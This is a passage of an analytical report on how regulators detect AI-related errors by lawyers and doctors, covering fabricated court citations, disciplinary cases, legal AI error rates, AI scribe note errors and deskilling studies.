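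The cases regulators know about are consistent with this. According to the Law Gazette, the SRA received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026, and the issues under investigation include inaccurate citations, supervision and confidentiality. That is about 0.3% of the reports the SRA now receives in a year.

The true number of cases involving AI may be much higher. A client can complain about bad advice without knowing that AI produced it, and the SRA may then treat the case as ordinary incompetence. Reports about solicitors' competence rose by 48% to more than 4,000 in a single year, according to Legal Futures' *Big spike in competence-related complaints to the SRA*. The SRA said that the issues it found in its review of continuing competence did not suggest concerns across the profession. Some of those reports may have begun with an AI error. This is partly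 good for complaint-triggered enforcement, because a complaint can succeed even if nobody identifies AI as the cause.

Repetition can also help investigators. A tired lawyer makes different mistakes in different files, whereas a tool that misreads a type of clause may misread it in much the same way each time. An investigator who finds the mistake in one file knows what to look for in the others. Running the same tool on the same document may also reproduce the mistake, although generative tools can answer the same request differently and vendors often replace the underlying models. *Opportunities for Regulators in the Age of AI* (Vignoles, 2026) suggests that regulators could use AI to identify themes across complaints. The ten firms in the example would generate five complaints on average, which might be enough to reveal a pattern if all five went to one regulator and described the fault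 clearly.

Whether AI errors are harder to notice than human ones depends on the error and on who reads the work. An invented source in a document that a judge or opponent will read is easier to catch than most human mistakes. An AI omission in a contract that only the client reads is probably at least as hard to catch as a human omission, and harder if the polished text around it reassures both client and lawyer. If better tools stop inventing sources but still sometimes misread real ones, a larger share of the remaining errors will be harder to notice.

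### Clients who check their professionals with AI

Clients can now get a cheap second opinion from a chatbot. *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (JUSTICE, 2026) describes a UK-wide survey of 3,287 people by the legal charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group. Of the 1,428 who had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 had used a chatbot to discuss it. People asked chatbots to explain legal jargon, check advice from lawyers and draft complaints.

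*People with legal problems turn to chatbots for emotional support* (Hilborne, 2026) describes research in which one client thought it "very unprofessional" that her solicitor, who was handling a property purchase, had used Google Maps to verify a building's height. Another asked whether it was appropriate for a conveyancer to request mortgage funds without the client's consent.

These clients had already seen something that bothered them, so the chatbot mainly helped them decide whether it was wrong. A chatbot helps more with noticing errors when a client gives it a whole contract and asks what is missing. Even then, the client's chatbot may run on the same model as the lawyer's tool and overlook the same clause. It may also raise false alarms. JUSTICE warns that chatbots designed to be friendly are more likely to reinforce false beliefs.

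AI can also discourage people from complaining. *LeO: Unhappy clients turning to AI* (Rose, 2026) describes an Ipsos survey of 2,196 adults commissioned by the Legal Ombudsman. In the previous year, 22% had made or considered a formal complaint about a regulated service, and 54% of those had used AI to help. Among people who used it to decide whether to complain, 47% said it influenced them not to and 32% said it influenced them to go ahead. The ombudsman has no information on what the chatbots told them. Some of the 47% may have dropped hopeless complaints, and others may have dropped good ones.

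The ombudsman also reviewed 200 complaint files, half of them about residential conveyancing, and found evidence of AI use in 51%. The signs included legal references that the reviewers could not substantiate and heavy use of bold text. These signs are imperfect because some people write that way without AI, and careful AI users leave no such traces.

The people who gain most from AI help may not be those who most need it. Among people who had made or considered a complaint, 70% of those under 35 used AI, compared with 16% of those over 55. In the New Zealand study, elderly patients were among the least likely to complain. If the same is true of legal clients, chatbots will mostly add complaints from people who were already more likely to complain.

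### Whether more complaints have led to more findings

Complaints about English lawyers have risen steeply. The SRA's *New data reveals significant rise in reports and investigations* (2026) gives official figures for solicitors, and the share in the last column follows from them:

| Six months | Reports of possible misconduct | Sent for investigation | Share sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to April 2024 | 5,654 | 937 | 17% |
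| November 2024 to April 2025 | 7,034 | 1,479 | 21% |
| November 2025 to April 2026 | 8,955 | 1,322 | 15% |

Reports rose by 58% in two years and investigations by 41%, but in the latest year reports rose while investigations fell. The extra reports still had some value. Over the two years, 3,301 additional reports accompanied 385 additional investigations, or about 12%, which is lower than the original 17%. The lower share may reflect overloaded staff as much as weaker complaints. Three outside law firms have provided about 50 people to help sift the reports, according to Legal Futures' *SRA highlights spike in conduct complaints amid "outsourcing ruse"*.

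Reports about barristers have risen less. The Bar Standards Board received 1,143 between April and September 2025, up 24%, and its director general said at the time that it had not identified a single cause (Legal Futures' *Reports to BSB about barrister conduct jump by 24%*). A spokesperson later told Legal IT Insider that AI-written reports could take longer to assess and were contributing to an increase of about 25% a year (*Bar Standards Board sees influx of AI-generated complaints against barristers*).

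It is unclear how much of the rise comes from AI. The Law Gazette reported that SRA board papers mentioned more clicks through Google and its generative AI search as one potential reason. The Legal Ombudsman's figures point to other causes too. It accepted 1,209 more complaints in 2025/26, and residential conveyancing accounted for 886 of that increase, mainly because of delays, poor communication and problems with registration after a sale. Accepted complaints about other property work and criminal law fell. If AI were simply making complaints easier to write, they would probably have risen in every area.

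More complaints to the ombudsman have not yet led to more findings against lawyers. It received 14,259 complaints in 2025/26, up 37%, but found poor service in 1,667, down from 1,778 the year before. The main reason seems to be limited capacity, because the ombudsman resolved about 8,200 complaints in each year. The quality of the complaints it investigated does not seem to have fallen, since evidence of poor service was found in 72% of those assessed for it, up slightly from 70%. Poor service also has a lower threshold than misconduct.

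The record on discipline is mixed. The SRA issued 176 fines in the year to October 2025, up from 94 the year before. Some of these may have come from its own checks on whether firms follow transparency rules, which had led to 55 fixed penalties by then. Of the 2,673 matters referred for investigation, it closed 1,777 without further action. At the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal, 12 of the 62 cases that went to a hearing ended with no order, the most in seven years.

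Applications to the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal from members of the public more than doubled in 2025, while referrals from the SRA fell, according to the tribunal's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The Law Gazette reports 40 applications from the public, up from 13 in 2024. People can apply if they disagree with the SRA's decision, but the tribunal has no power to gather evidence for them. Someone who suspects that a solicitor never checked an AI draft would have to find the proof without the tribunal's help.

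It is too early to judge the newest complaints. The SRA aims to finish 93% of its investigations within 12 months, and a tribunal hearing takes longer, so many penalties arising from reports made in early 2026 would not appear until 2027. Lennox (2026) reports in *AI-Driven Spike In Complaints May Not Mean More Sanctions* that AI is helping clients raise possible misconduct that might once have gone unreported, but experts don't necessarily expect more penalties.

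The SRA's figures also allow a rough estimate of how the surge would affect the 500 clients who each lost $200. If each client became 58% more likely to complain, in line with the rise in reports, and the SRA investigated 15% of complaints instead of 17%, the chance that anyone investigates the lawyer would rise from about 8% to about 11%.

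## Lawyers: errors that judges and opponents can check

Almost everything known about AI errors by lawyers comes from documents filed in court. In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York sanctioned lawyers whose brief cited decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Courts in dozens of countries have since found fabricated citations in other filings. These citations are easy to check, so complaint-triggered enforcement should be more likely to catch them than other AI errors.

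### How many fabricated citations courts have found

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations, false statements or sources that an AI tool presents as real. It held 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin says it covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. It leaves out false citations that no court discussed.

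The number of cases rose steeply and then began to fall. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the worldwide total at 712 in late December 2025, with about 90% of the decisions written that year. For 2026, Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first eight weeks of the fourth. He attributes most of the fall to better AI models and tools. Robert quotes him as saying that there are not "that many cases, all things considered".

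The fall is probably smaller than it looks, because many decisions enter the database late. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the total leaves 944 from earlier years, about 230 more than the database held at the end of 2025. Since nearly one in four of the older cases was added after 2025 ended, the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow too. Decisions also come weeks or months after the filings they concern.

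The database has 11 American cases from 2023 and 37 from 2024. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, breaks down the later ones:

| American cases in the database | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 524 | 668 |
| Involving people who represented themselves | 308 | 405 |
| Involving lawyers | 208 | 256 |
| With a monetary sanction | 97 | 58 |
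| With a disciplinary referral | 59 | 21 |

Most of these cases are irrelevant to professional discipline because they involve people representing themselves, who have no licence to lose. The same is true in Britain. Of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents collected by the barrister Matthew Lee, 64% are attributed to people without lawyers and 18% to lawyers or their firms, with the rest mixed or unclear (Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

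No list of these cases is complete. In early June 2026, Charlotin's database had 1,058 American cases, while the legal research services Lexis and Westlaw had flagged 889 and 797 respectively, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). About 720 of Charlotin's cases came from federal courts and 340 from state courts, although state courts handle far more litigation. Many rulings by state trial judges never appear in a searchable database, so the state figure is probably much too low.

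Even in the federal courts, these cases are a tiny share of the workload. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* counts 367 federal cases in 2025, when about 633,000 federal civil cases were pending, or roughly one for every 1,700. Opposing lawyers have every reason to expose fabricated citations, so this low rate is better evidence that the problem is uncommon in court than the GMC's eight complaints are that it is uncommon among doctors. It is still weak evidence, because many lawsuits end before anyone files a substantial brief, and where the other side has no lawyer, an overworked judge may be the only person able to check. UNC Law Library makes the same point about its own counts, which cover only lawyers and litigants whom somebody caught and a court then wrote about.

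### Which lawyers get caught

Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, looked up the lawyers behind 114 American cases in the database decided between June 2023 and early October 2025 (*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*). They came from 129 firms and offices. Half of these were solo practices, 40% had between 2 and 25 lawyers, and only two had more than 1,000. The lawyers at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%. The remaining 13% were matters such as bankruptcy and probate. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases, with ChatGPT involved in 18 of them and Westlaw's AI tools in six.

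Solo practitioners have no colleague to read a draft and less money for specialist software, so they may well make more of these errors. The figures can't prove this because Pfefferkorn had no count of the briefs that lawyers at firms of each size file. Large firms may also catch more mistakes before filing.

The plaintiffs' share may be overstated for a similar reason. Companies and insurers are often defendants, and they can afford lawyers who check every citation in the other side's brief, so a plaintiff's error may be more likely to be discovered than a defendant's.

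Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, and courts faulted one family lawyer in four cases within 30 days. A judge handling one lawsuit may not know what the same lawyer filed in another court. A regulator can connect the cases, but only if somebody reports them.

### From a judge's finding to a referral

When a judge writes a decision about a fabricated citation, somebody has already noticed the error, and the signature on the brief shows who is responsible. But often nobody seems to tell the regulator. In 2025 the database recorded 59 disciplinary referrals for 208 American cases involving lawyers, or 28%. In the first seven months of 2026 it recorded 21 for 256, or 8%.

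Sanctions and referrals both fell as a share of cases, though Langham takes them as a sign that judges have lost patience. Some of the fall comes from unfinished cases. In an early version of the database, Charlotin listed 17 decisions about American lawyers dated 10 to 23 January 2026. Two mentioned a referral to the bar. Four ended with only a warning or a warning plus an order to hire local counsel, four had no recorded consequence, and two were orders to show cause, in which a judge asks the lawyer to explain before deciding on a penalty. Some decisions in the last two groups may have led to referrals later.

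The referral count is also a minimum for the number of cases that reach regulators, since opponents and clients can complain directly and regulators can read about cases in the news. However, a referral does not guarantee discipline. A judge may reasonably think a warning is enough for an apologetic lawyer's first mistake, but a regulator that never hears about that mistake cannot recognise a second one as part of a habit.

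Some judges do much more. UIC Law Library describes two decisions that federal judges in Alabama issued on 31 March 2026. In one, the judge suspended a lawyer from the district's courts for three months, disqualified the lawyer and the firm from the case, and ordered them to pay more than $47,000 of the other side's fees. In the other, the judge ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 and recommended that the Alabama State Bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise. Both judges also referred the lawyers to licensing authorities, because a federal judge cannot take away a state licence.

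### How individual cases reached a penalty

In April 2025 the city of Cleveland asked a federal court to dismiss a security company's lawsuit. The company's lawyer filed a brief in reply, and about two weeks later the city told the court that four of the cited cases did not exist and that some quotations were not in the opinions cited (Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026)). The judge, who could not find the cases either, gave the lawyer until September to produce them. The lawyer sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them. At a later hearing the lawyer offered three different cases and did not admit to using AI until the judge asked.

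The federal court imposed a $7,500 penalty in October 2025 and ordered the lawyer to send its decision to the client and the local bar association. The bar association brought disciplinary charges that year over five client matters, and the Supreme Court of Ohio suspended the lawyer indefinitely on 24 November 2026. The opponent had spotted the error in two weeks, but the suspension took about a year and a half. The Ohio court punished the lawyer both for dishonesty about the four cases and for neglecting other clients, including a couple who had already won a $625,000 malpractice judgment. The outcome therefore doesn't show what penalty the fabricated citations alone would have brought.

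Justice Frederick Myers, a judge in Ontario, could not find several cases that a Toronto family lawyer had cited in a document in spring 2025, and asked whether ChatGPT had written it. The lawyer said no, then blamed a member of staff and apologised, and the judge accepted the apology. According to Mach (2026), in *‘Out of character’*, the lawyer eventually admitted having prepared the document personally, after an investigator from the Law Society of Ontario, which regulates the province's lawyers, asked for the staff member's name.

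The Law Society Tribunal suspended the lawyer for six months in July 2026, a little over a year after the judge's discovery, and ordered a payment of $10,000. It called the reliance on ChatGPT reckless but was "extremely troubled" by the repeated lies. The lawyer had practised for 30 years without discipline and was representing the client for free. If the lawyer had told the truth at the start, the penalty would probably have been much lighter, and the case might have gone no further than the judge.

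One suspension can quickly lead to another without a client complaint. On 3 June 2026 the United States Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit suspended an immigration lawyer for six months for filing a brief with AI hallucinations and making false statements about the use of AI. Disciplinary lawyers at two federal departments asked the Board of Immigration Appeals, the Justice Department's appeal body for immigration cases, to suspend the lawyer too, and it did so on 1 July (Board of Immigration Appeals' *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (2026)). The board's rules require an immediate suspension once it receives a certified copy of a federal court's order suspending a lawyer. The lawyer denied knowingly misleading the Ninth Circuit and argued that clients would suffer, but the board left the suspension in place.

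In the English case, the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal was hearing charges against a registered foreign lawyer convicted of knowingly employing someone who had no right to work in Britain. The lawyer's written defence, filed in March 2026, contained misleading quotations and citations from an AI tool, and the SRA spotted them because it was the opposing party (Dino (2026), in *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations*). The lawyer admitted using AI and sent a second set of citations that were little better. The lawyer then used AI to draft an email explaining the mistakes, and that email contained further errors.

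The SRA did not allege dishonesty, but the tribunal struck the lawyer off the register of foreign lawyers and said either the conviction or the false citations would have justified doing so. Its reason was the "repeated disregard for verifying submissions". In November 2026, the president of the European Court of Human Rights similarly approved a two-year ban on a Romanian lawyer who had acknowledged using AI. The judges had found non-existent cases and invented paragraphs attributed to genuine judgments, and considered these a repeated pattern of errors (Irish Legal News' *ECtHR bars Romanian lawyer for two years over AI-generated citations*). The ban covers only proceedings before that court.

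Carelessness can therefore end a career if it continues after a warning. In more usual cases, the lawyer's response matters a great deal. *After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) reviewed 100 recent American cases involving lawyers and found that serious consequences were much more common when the lawyer had misled the court, shifted blame or repeated the error, and much less common when the lawyer had promptly admitted it. The gravity of the original error still mattered, and candour may not explain the whole gap, since lawyers who own up quickly may differ in other ways from those who do not.

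Rewarding honesty makes sense because a judge wants the filing corrected quickly. It also means the published suspensions mostly involve lawyers who erred and lied. Lawyers who misuse AI just as badly but apologise at once are more likely to receive a warning, and their regulator may never learn of it.

### What regulators have counted

The SRA's 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing in the year to July 2026 include more than false citations. According to the Law Gazette, the regulator is also seeing solicitors enter confidential client information into public tools such as ChatGPT. A client would rarely discover this alone, so a report is more likely to come from inside the firm. The SRA also warns that a supervisor may be in breach if a junior's false citations reach a court without adequate review.

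California has taken a few cases further. By April 2026 its State Bar Court had suspended one lawyer over false citations, and State Bar prosecutors had charged two more (Law360's *Calif. Bar Touts Crackdown On Alleged Atty AI Misuse*). All three cases began with documents filed in court. The suspended lawyer had called the errors "typographical" and denied that AI was responsible, and a federal judge had already imposed a $1,500 sanction. The lawyer accepted culpability for filing a motion that cited non-existent decisions and was suspended for 30 days, with the rest of a one-year term on probation. Charges against the other two include moral turpitude, which covers dishonesty.

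Three cases is a small number for a state with well over 150,000 active lawyers, though discipline is slow and more may follow. In Victoria, Australia, the legal regulator has published a warning instead of a count. *Regulator reveals complaint hotspots and top risks for lawyers* (Neilson, 2026) reports that the regulator's *Risk Outlook 2026* treats failure to verify AI output as "extremely serious", particularly where it harms consumers or burdens the courts. The regulator's research arm found that almost 40% of Victorian lawyers had used generative AI tools. If even a small fraction of them failed to check the output, there would be many more breaches than any of these regulators has recorded.

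### How often legal AI tools are wrong

The best-known error rate for legal research tools, hallucinations on 17% to 33% of queries, comes from a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues. It tested 2024 versions of products from Lexis and from Westlaw's owner. These products use retrieval-augmented generation, meaning they search a collection of legal documents and then write an answer from what they find. They may be much better now, so the figure is a poor guide to the tools lawyers use in late 2026.

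More recent tests still found frequent errors, although most used models that newer ones now outperform. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, built eight such systems by combining two search methods with four language models. They asked each system 317 questions about European data protection law and Luxembourg's civil law, and counted answers with at least one claim that the reference material contradicted or did not support. The lowest rate was 8%, on civil law, for a system using GPT-5. The highest was 48%, on data protection, for a system using a small open model. The best system on data protection had a rate of 20%. These were research prototypes, so the rates may not match those of commercial products.

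Commercial tools did badly on a harder task. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested the survey features of Westlaw and Lexis, which their makers say can compare the laws of all 50 states, on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance laws. Westlaw's tool answered 58% correctly and Lexis's 64%, where always answering yes would have scored 50%. The questions were more demanding than everyday research, and Westlaw's 300-character limit on questions meant the researchers had to cut the background they supplied.

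Westlaw's tool reported 596 laws that did not exist, according to the official comparison tables. A lawyer could discover such a mistake by opening the cited statute. Lexis's tool had the opposite problem, finding only 29% of the laws that did exist. A lawyer who receives an incomplete list of states with a certain rule gets no sign that others are missing, and neither does the client. The government lawyers who compiled the official tables also overlooked unemployment programmes or laws in five states, which a research tool built by the Stanford team found.

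General chatbots invent citations less often than their reputation suggests, but often enough to matter in a long brief. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT's free version and checked more than 8,000 citations. The newest, GPT-5.1 from late 2025, produced false citations 6.57% of the time, more often than an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The underlying paper, *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), counts a citation as false if the case does not exist or the reference belongs to a different case.

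At that rate, if errors were independent, a brief with 20 unchecked citations would have a 74% chance of containing at least one false one. At a 1% rate, the chance would be 18%. Errors probably cluster in some briefs, which would lower both figures. Paid versions and newer models are likely to do better, which fits Charlotin's explanation for the fall in cases.

Even if lawyers cited fewer invented cases, their remaining errors could still do harm. Liu and colleagues distinguish five kinds of false citation. A database search is enough to expose a case that does not exist or a name that does not match its reference. Detecting a wrong page number, a misquotation or a real case cited for something it does not say requires the text of the decision, and usually somebody to read it. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit observed in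 February 2026 that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or misstatements of law.

Specialist tools also make this kind of mistake. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an American public defender says that the AI tools from Westlaw and Lexis produce reasonable-sounding text but often cite cases that do not support it. In October 2026, a federal court dealt with filings whose writer admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them (*Commit or Abstain?*, 2026).

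Invented cases also help courts find subtler mistakes. In the Cleveland lawsuit, the federal judge found that the lawyer's brief cited four fabricated cases and misrepresented seven real ones. The city had already complained about false quotations, but the fabricated cases gave the court a strong reason to read the rest closely. As tools stop inventing cases, judges and opponents will lose that signal, and a brief that only misstates real decisions may get ordinary scrutiny. The number of court decisions about such errors could then fall faster than the number of errors.

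### Contracts, wills and private advice

Court work has safeguards that most other legal work lacks. A filing is usually open to the public, the opponent pays a lawyer to attack it, and a judge has to decide whether it is right. Courts sometimes also tell clients about errors they might never have noticed. The federal judge in the Ohio case ordered the lawyer to give the client a copy of the sanction decision, and Charlotin lists other cases with similar orders.

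The other side's lawyer also reads a contract, but their job is to protect the other party, so they have little reason to mention a missing clause that would have helped the first lawyer's client. Often nobody but the client reads a will until the client has died. In a property purchase, the client usually relies on the solicitor's summary of the documents. A letter of advice may be read only by the client, who paid for it because they could not answer the question themselves.

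The public defender's complaint about Westlaw and Lexis gave an example in which a lawyer asks whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence and gets the answer that its courts are split, supported by a case that does not say so. If the lawyer repeats this in a brief, the prosecutor can read the case and point out the mistake. A lawyer could also rely on the same answer when privately advising a defendant to turn down a plea bargain. If the defendant then lost at trial, the advice would look like a failed gamble, and people outside the lawyer's office might never see the false statement of law.

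Every penalty described above followed from a document that a lawyer had submitted to a court or tribunal. No regulator seems to have published a decision disciplining a lawyer for an AI error in a contract, a will or private advice. Such cases may exist, since some regulators resolve minor matters privately and a decision about bad drafting may not mention AI. The SRA's investigations into confidentiality come closest, but they concern what solicitors typed into a tool, which can cause harm even if the tool's answer is correct.

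Lawyers may make fewer or less harmful AI errors in this work. A standard lease needs no case citations, and a firm that starts from a tested template leaves less for the software to make up. Court filings do need precise references, which language models have been prone to fabricate.

Another possible explanation is that most lawyers began using generative AI only after 2023, so the first disputes over wills and long leases may not have arisen yet. But if lawyers make mistakes in contracts and advice at rates similar to those in the tests above, some clients must already have lost money through poor drafting or a missed law.

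Regulators thus know the most about the errors that courts could already correct. Charlotin's falling counts are good news about fabricated citations in litigation, but they are almost no help in judging the quality of AI-assisted work that never reaches a judge. To learn how often AI goes wrong in that work, somebody would have to review the files of clients who have not complained.

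## Doctors: errors that patients rarely see

Hospitals and auditors have begun to check AI-assisted medical work that no patient complained about. Their checks and some experiments point to three ways AI can lead a doctor to harm a patient. The software may write a wrong or incomplete note, the doctor may accept a wrong diagnosis from it or dismiss a right one, or the doctor may lose skills by relying on it. Patients have no opposing lawyer to check the notes for mistakes, so most of these errors come to light only if a doctor catches them or somebody gets hurt.

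### Errors in AI scribes' notes

In July and August 2024, 31 volunteer doctors at the University of California, Davis, used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 clinic notes. For *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked them to rate some of their own drafts. The doctors rated 356, usually on the same day.

| Problem in the draft | Share of rated notes |
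|---|---|
| Left out something the doctor would have included | 18% |
| Contained something nobody had said | 11.5% |
| Misreported or misattributed something that was said | 9.3% |
| Contained an error that risked serious harm if nobody corrected it | 5.3% |

Two-thirds of the drafts had no problems. The serious errors included a wrong dose in a treatment plan and a diagnosis of diabetes in a patient who didn't have it. One draft left out the patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication.

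These were drafts for doctors to correct. In *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Atiku (2026) analysed 74 official documents and found that guidance on AI scribes treats the clinician's check as the central safeguard. At Davis, the vendor had data on doctors' edits for 960 notes. Doctors typically changed 9% of the words, and they left 14.9% of the notes untouched. Some doctors changed an average of 2% of the words, while others changed more than two-thirds.

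If serious errors were as common in the untouched notes as in the rest, about 0.8% of all notes, or 60 of the 7,545, would have gone into patients' records with a serious error. This rough estimate is too high if doctors mostly leave good drafts alone, and too low if they often fix one line and miss another. The doctors rating the notes probably also missed some omissions, because a doctor who has forgotten a remark can't notice that it is missing from the note.

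British doctors report a similar mix of habits. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 GPs who used AI scribes, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. 41% corrected nearly all of the documentation, and 16% corrected a tenth of it or less. Some of the 16% may have software that makes few errors, and others may not be checking for errors.

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports worse results. Before the province approved 20 scribe products in 2025, its procurement agency gave each vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and clinicians assessed the notes. Twelve products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine made things up, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental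 health in at least one of the two notes. In the scoring for approval, accuracy counted for 4% and a vendor's presence in Ontario for 30%.

Two recordings are too few to establish an error rate for everyday use, and the products may have improved since. The vendors also produced their notes unobserved and had a chance to try more than once, so the results could make the products look better than they are. Doctors quoted by JMIR, a publisher of digital health research, replied that scribes are accurate when a physician reviews the note. The Davis data suggest that some notes get little or no review.

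Patients who need an interpreter may face extra errors. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* reports a test of two products on simulated consultations that contained 20 interpreting mistakes. Of the nine mistakes that left something out, one product repeated six in its note and the other seven. A patient who needs an interpreter is also likely to have trouble checking a note in English.

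### What each person could know about a missing allergy

Patients are unusually well placed to notice when an AI scribe leaves out a penicillin allergy. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a test on simulated medication histories in which the software got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, including an allergy to prawns that it recorded as "nil known". An entry like that is worse than a blank, because a blank might prompt the next doctor to ask about allergies.

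The patient knows about the allergy, remembers mentioning it and can often read the note. Since 2021, American rules have required most providers to give patients prompt access to their electronic notes. In a 2020 survey by Sigall Bell and colleagues, 21% of nearly 23,000 American patients who had read a note reported a mistake, and about four in ten of those thought it was serious. Those notes predate AI scribes. But a patient who spots the missing allergy will probably just ask the practice to add it, which solves the patient's problem without alerting the regulator that the doctor signs notes unread.

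Some patients ask about the software itself. Ontario's Auditor General, Shelley Spence, noticed at a recent appointment that her doctor was using an AI scribe and asked the practice to make sure somebody checked the notes, according to CP24 (2026). Her case is unusual because she had just audited these products.

The patient at Davis whose draft note left out weight loss and fatigue would have found the error harder to notice. Both can be early signs of cancer, but a patient may mention them in passing and see nothing wrong with a note that omits them. If a doctor diagnoses cancer a year later, the patient may remember raising the symptoms, but the signed note will have no record of them.

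The next doctor sees a signed note and may have no way to tell that software drafted it. An older record or a pharmacist's list might contradict the note. If the patient reacts to penicillin, the next doctor learns that the note was wrong but not why, since the patient might never have mentioned the allergy or the first doctor might have forgotten to write it down. The next doctor will probably treat the reaction and correct the record.

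The regulator learns of the case only when somebody reports it. Its investigators can then obtain the signed note and ask both doctors what happened. A recording of the consultation would show whether the patient mentioned the allergy, but the provider may have deleted it by then. Editing data might show that the doctor left the draft unchanged, but a doctor can also do that after reading a good draft carefully. Even at Davis, where the hospital was studying the question, the vendor could supply these data for only 13% of the notes because of technical problems.

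Ontario's doctors did not have to confirm in the software that they had checked a note, and the Auditor General recommended requiring this. Doctors might soon start confirming by reflex, but the requirement would still help regulators. A doctor who confirmed without reading the note would have made a false statement, and regulators punish dishonesty more severely than carelessness.

### Wrong suggestions and ignored right ones

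In diagnosis, the patient usually sees neither the software's suggestion nor the doctor's reaction to it. The best evidence on the effect of wrong suggestions comes from experiments. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. The researchers planted errors in one group's advice on three of the cases. That group scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the other group.

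Both groups had AI advice, so the trial can't show whether doctors with bad advice do worse than doctors with none. A simulated study of 223 health professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, made that comparison. Correct advice made an accurate decision much more likely, and wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below the level reached without AI. The same review reports that showing the software's reasons did not reliably help and sometimes increased trust in wrong advice.

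Errors are far more common in these experiments than in any tool a hospital would keep, and the experiments use written cases instead of patients. A trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found less to worry about. Some doctors had a chatbot's help with their consultations and others did not. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the two groups' notes apart, so the doctors don't seem to have copied the chatbot's output wholesale. The trial doesn't show what they would have done with output that was wrong in one important detail, because a few such cases would hardly change the notes as a whole.

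Doctors also ignore good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* refers to an earlier trial, published in 2024, in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 American doctors. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Models have improved a great deal since then, so ignoring their advice probably does more harm now.

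The threat of complaints might push doctors towards accepting whatever the software suggests. A doctor who wrongly overrules it may leave a log showing that the software was right, whereas a doctor who accepts a wrong suggestion can at least say that the software recommended it. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), thinks that doctors could see agreeing as less risky. Whether doctors behave this way is uncertain, but if they do, patients are unlikely to notice, because a missed diagnosis looks the same to them whether the doctor trusted bad advice, ignored good advice or had none.

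### Whether doctors lose skill

Most of the evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Patients of doctors who find adenomas more often are less likely to develop bowel cancer later, so the detection rate is a good measure of skill.

At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopy, and then used it on some days but not others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI by the same 19 experienced doctors. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence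 interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Critics have offered other explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the software arrived, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI, and that busier doctors may be more tired or rushed. The number rose mainly because Poland's screening programme was suspended, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they may have changed their habits instead. In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that when software takes over one part of a task, doctors may shift their attention to other parts, and that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals let the unaided skill lapse. In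 their reply to the letters, the Polish researchers called their work hypothesis-generating.

A newer Norwegian trial found no lasting drop in the share of colonoscopies that detected a polyp of at least 5 mm. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI.

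| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

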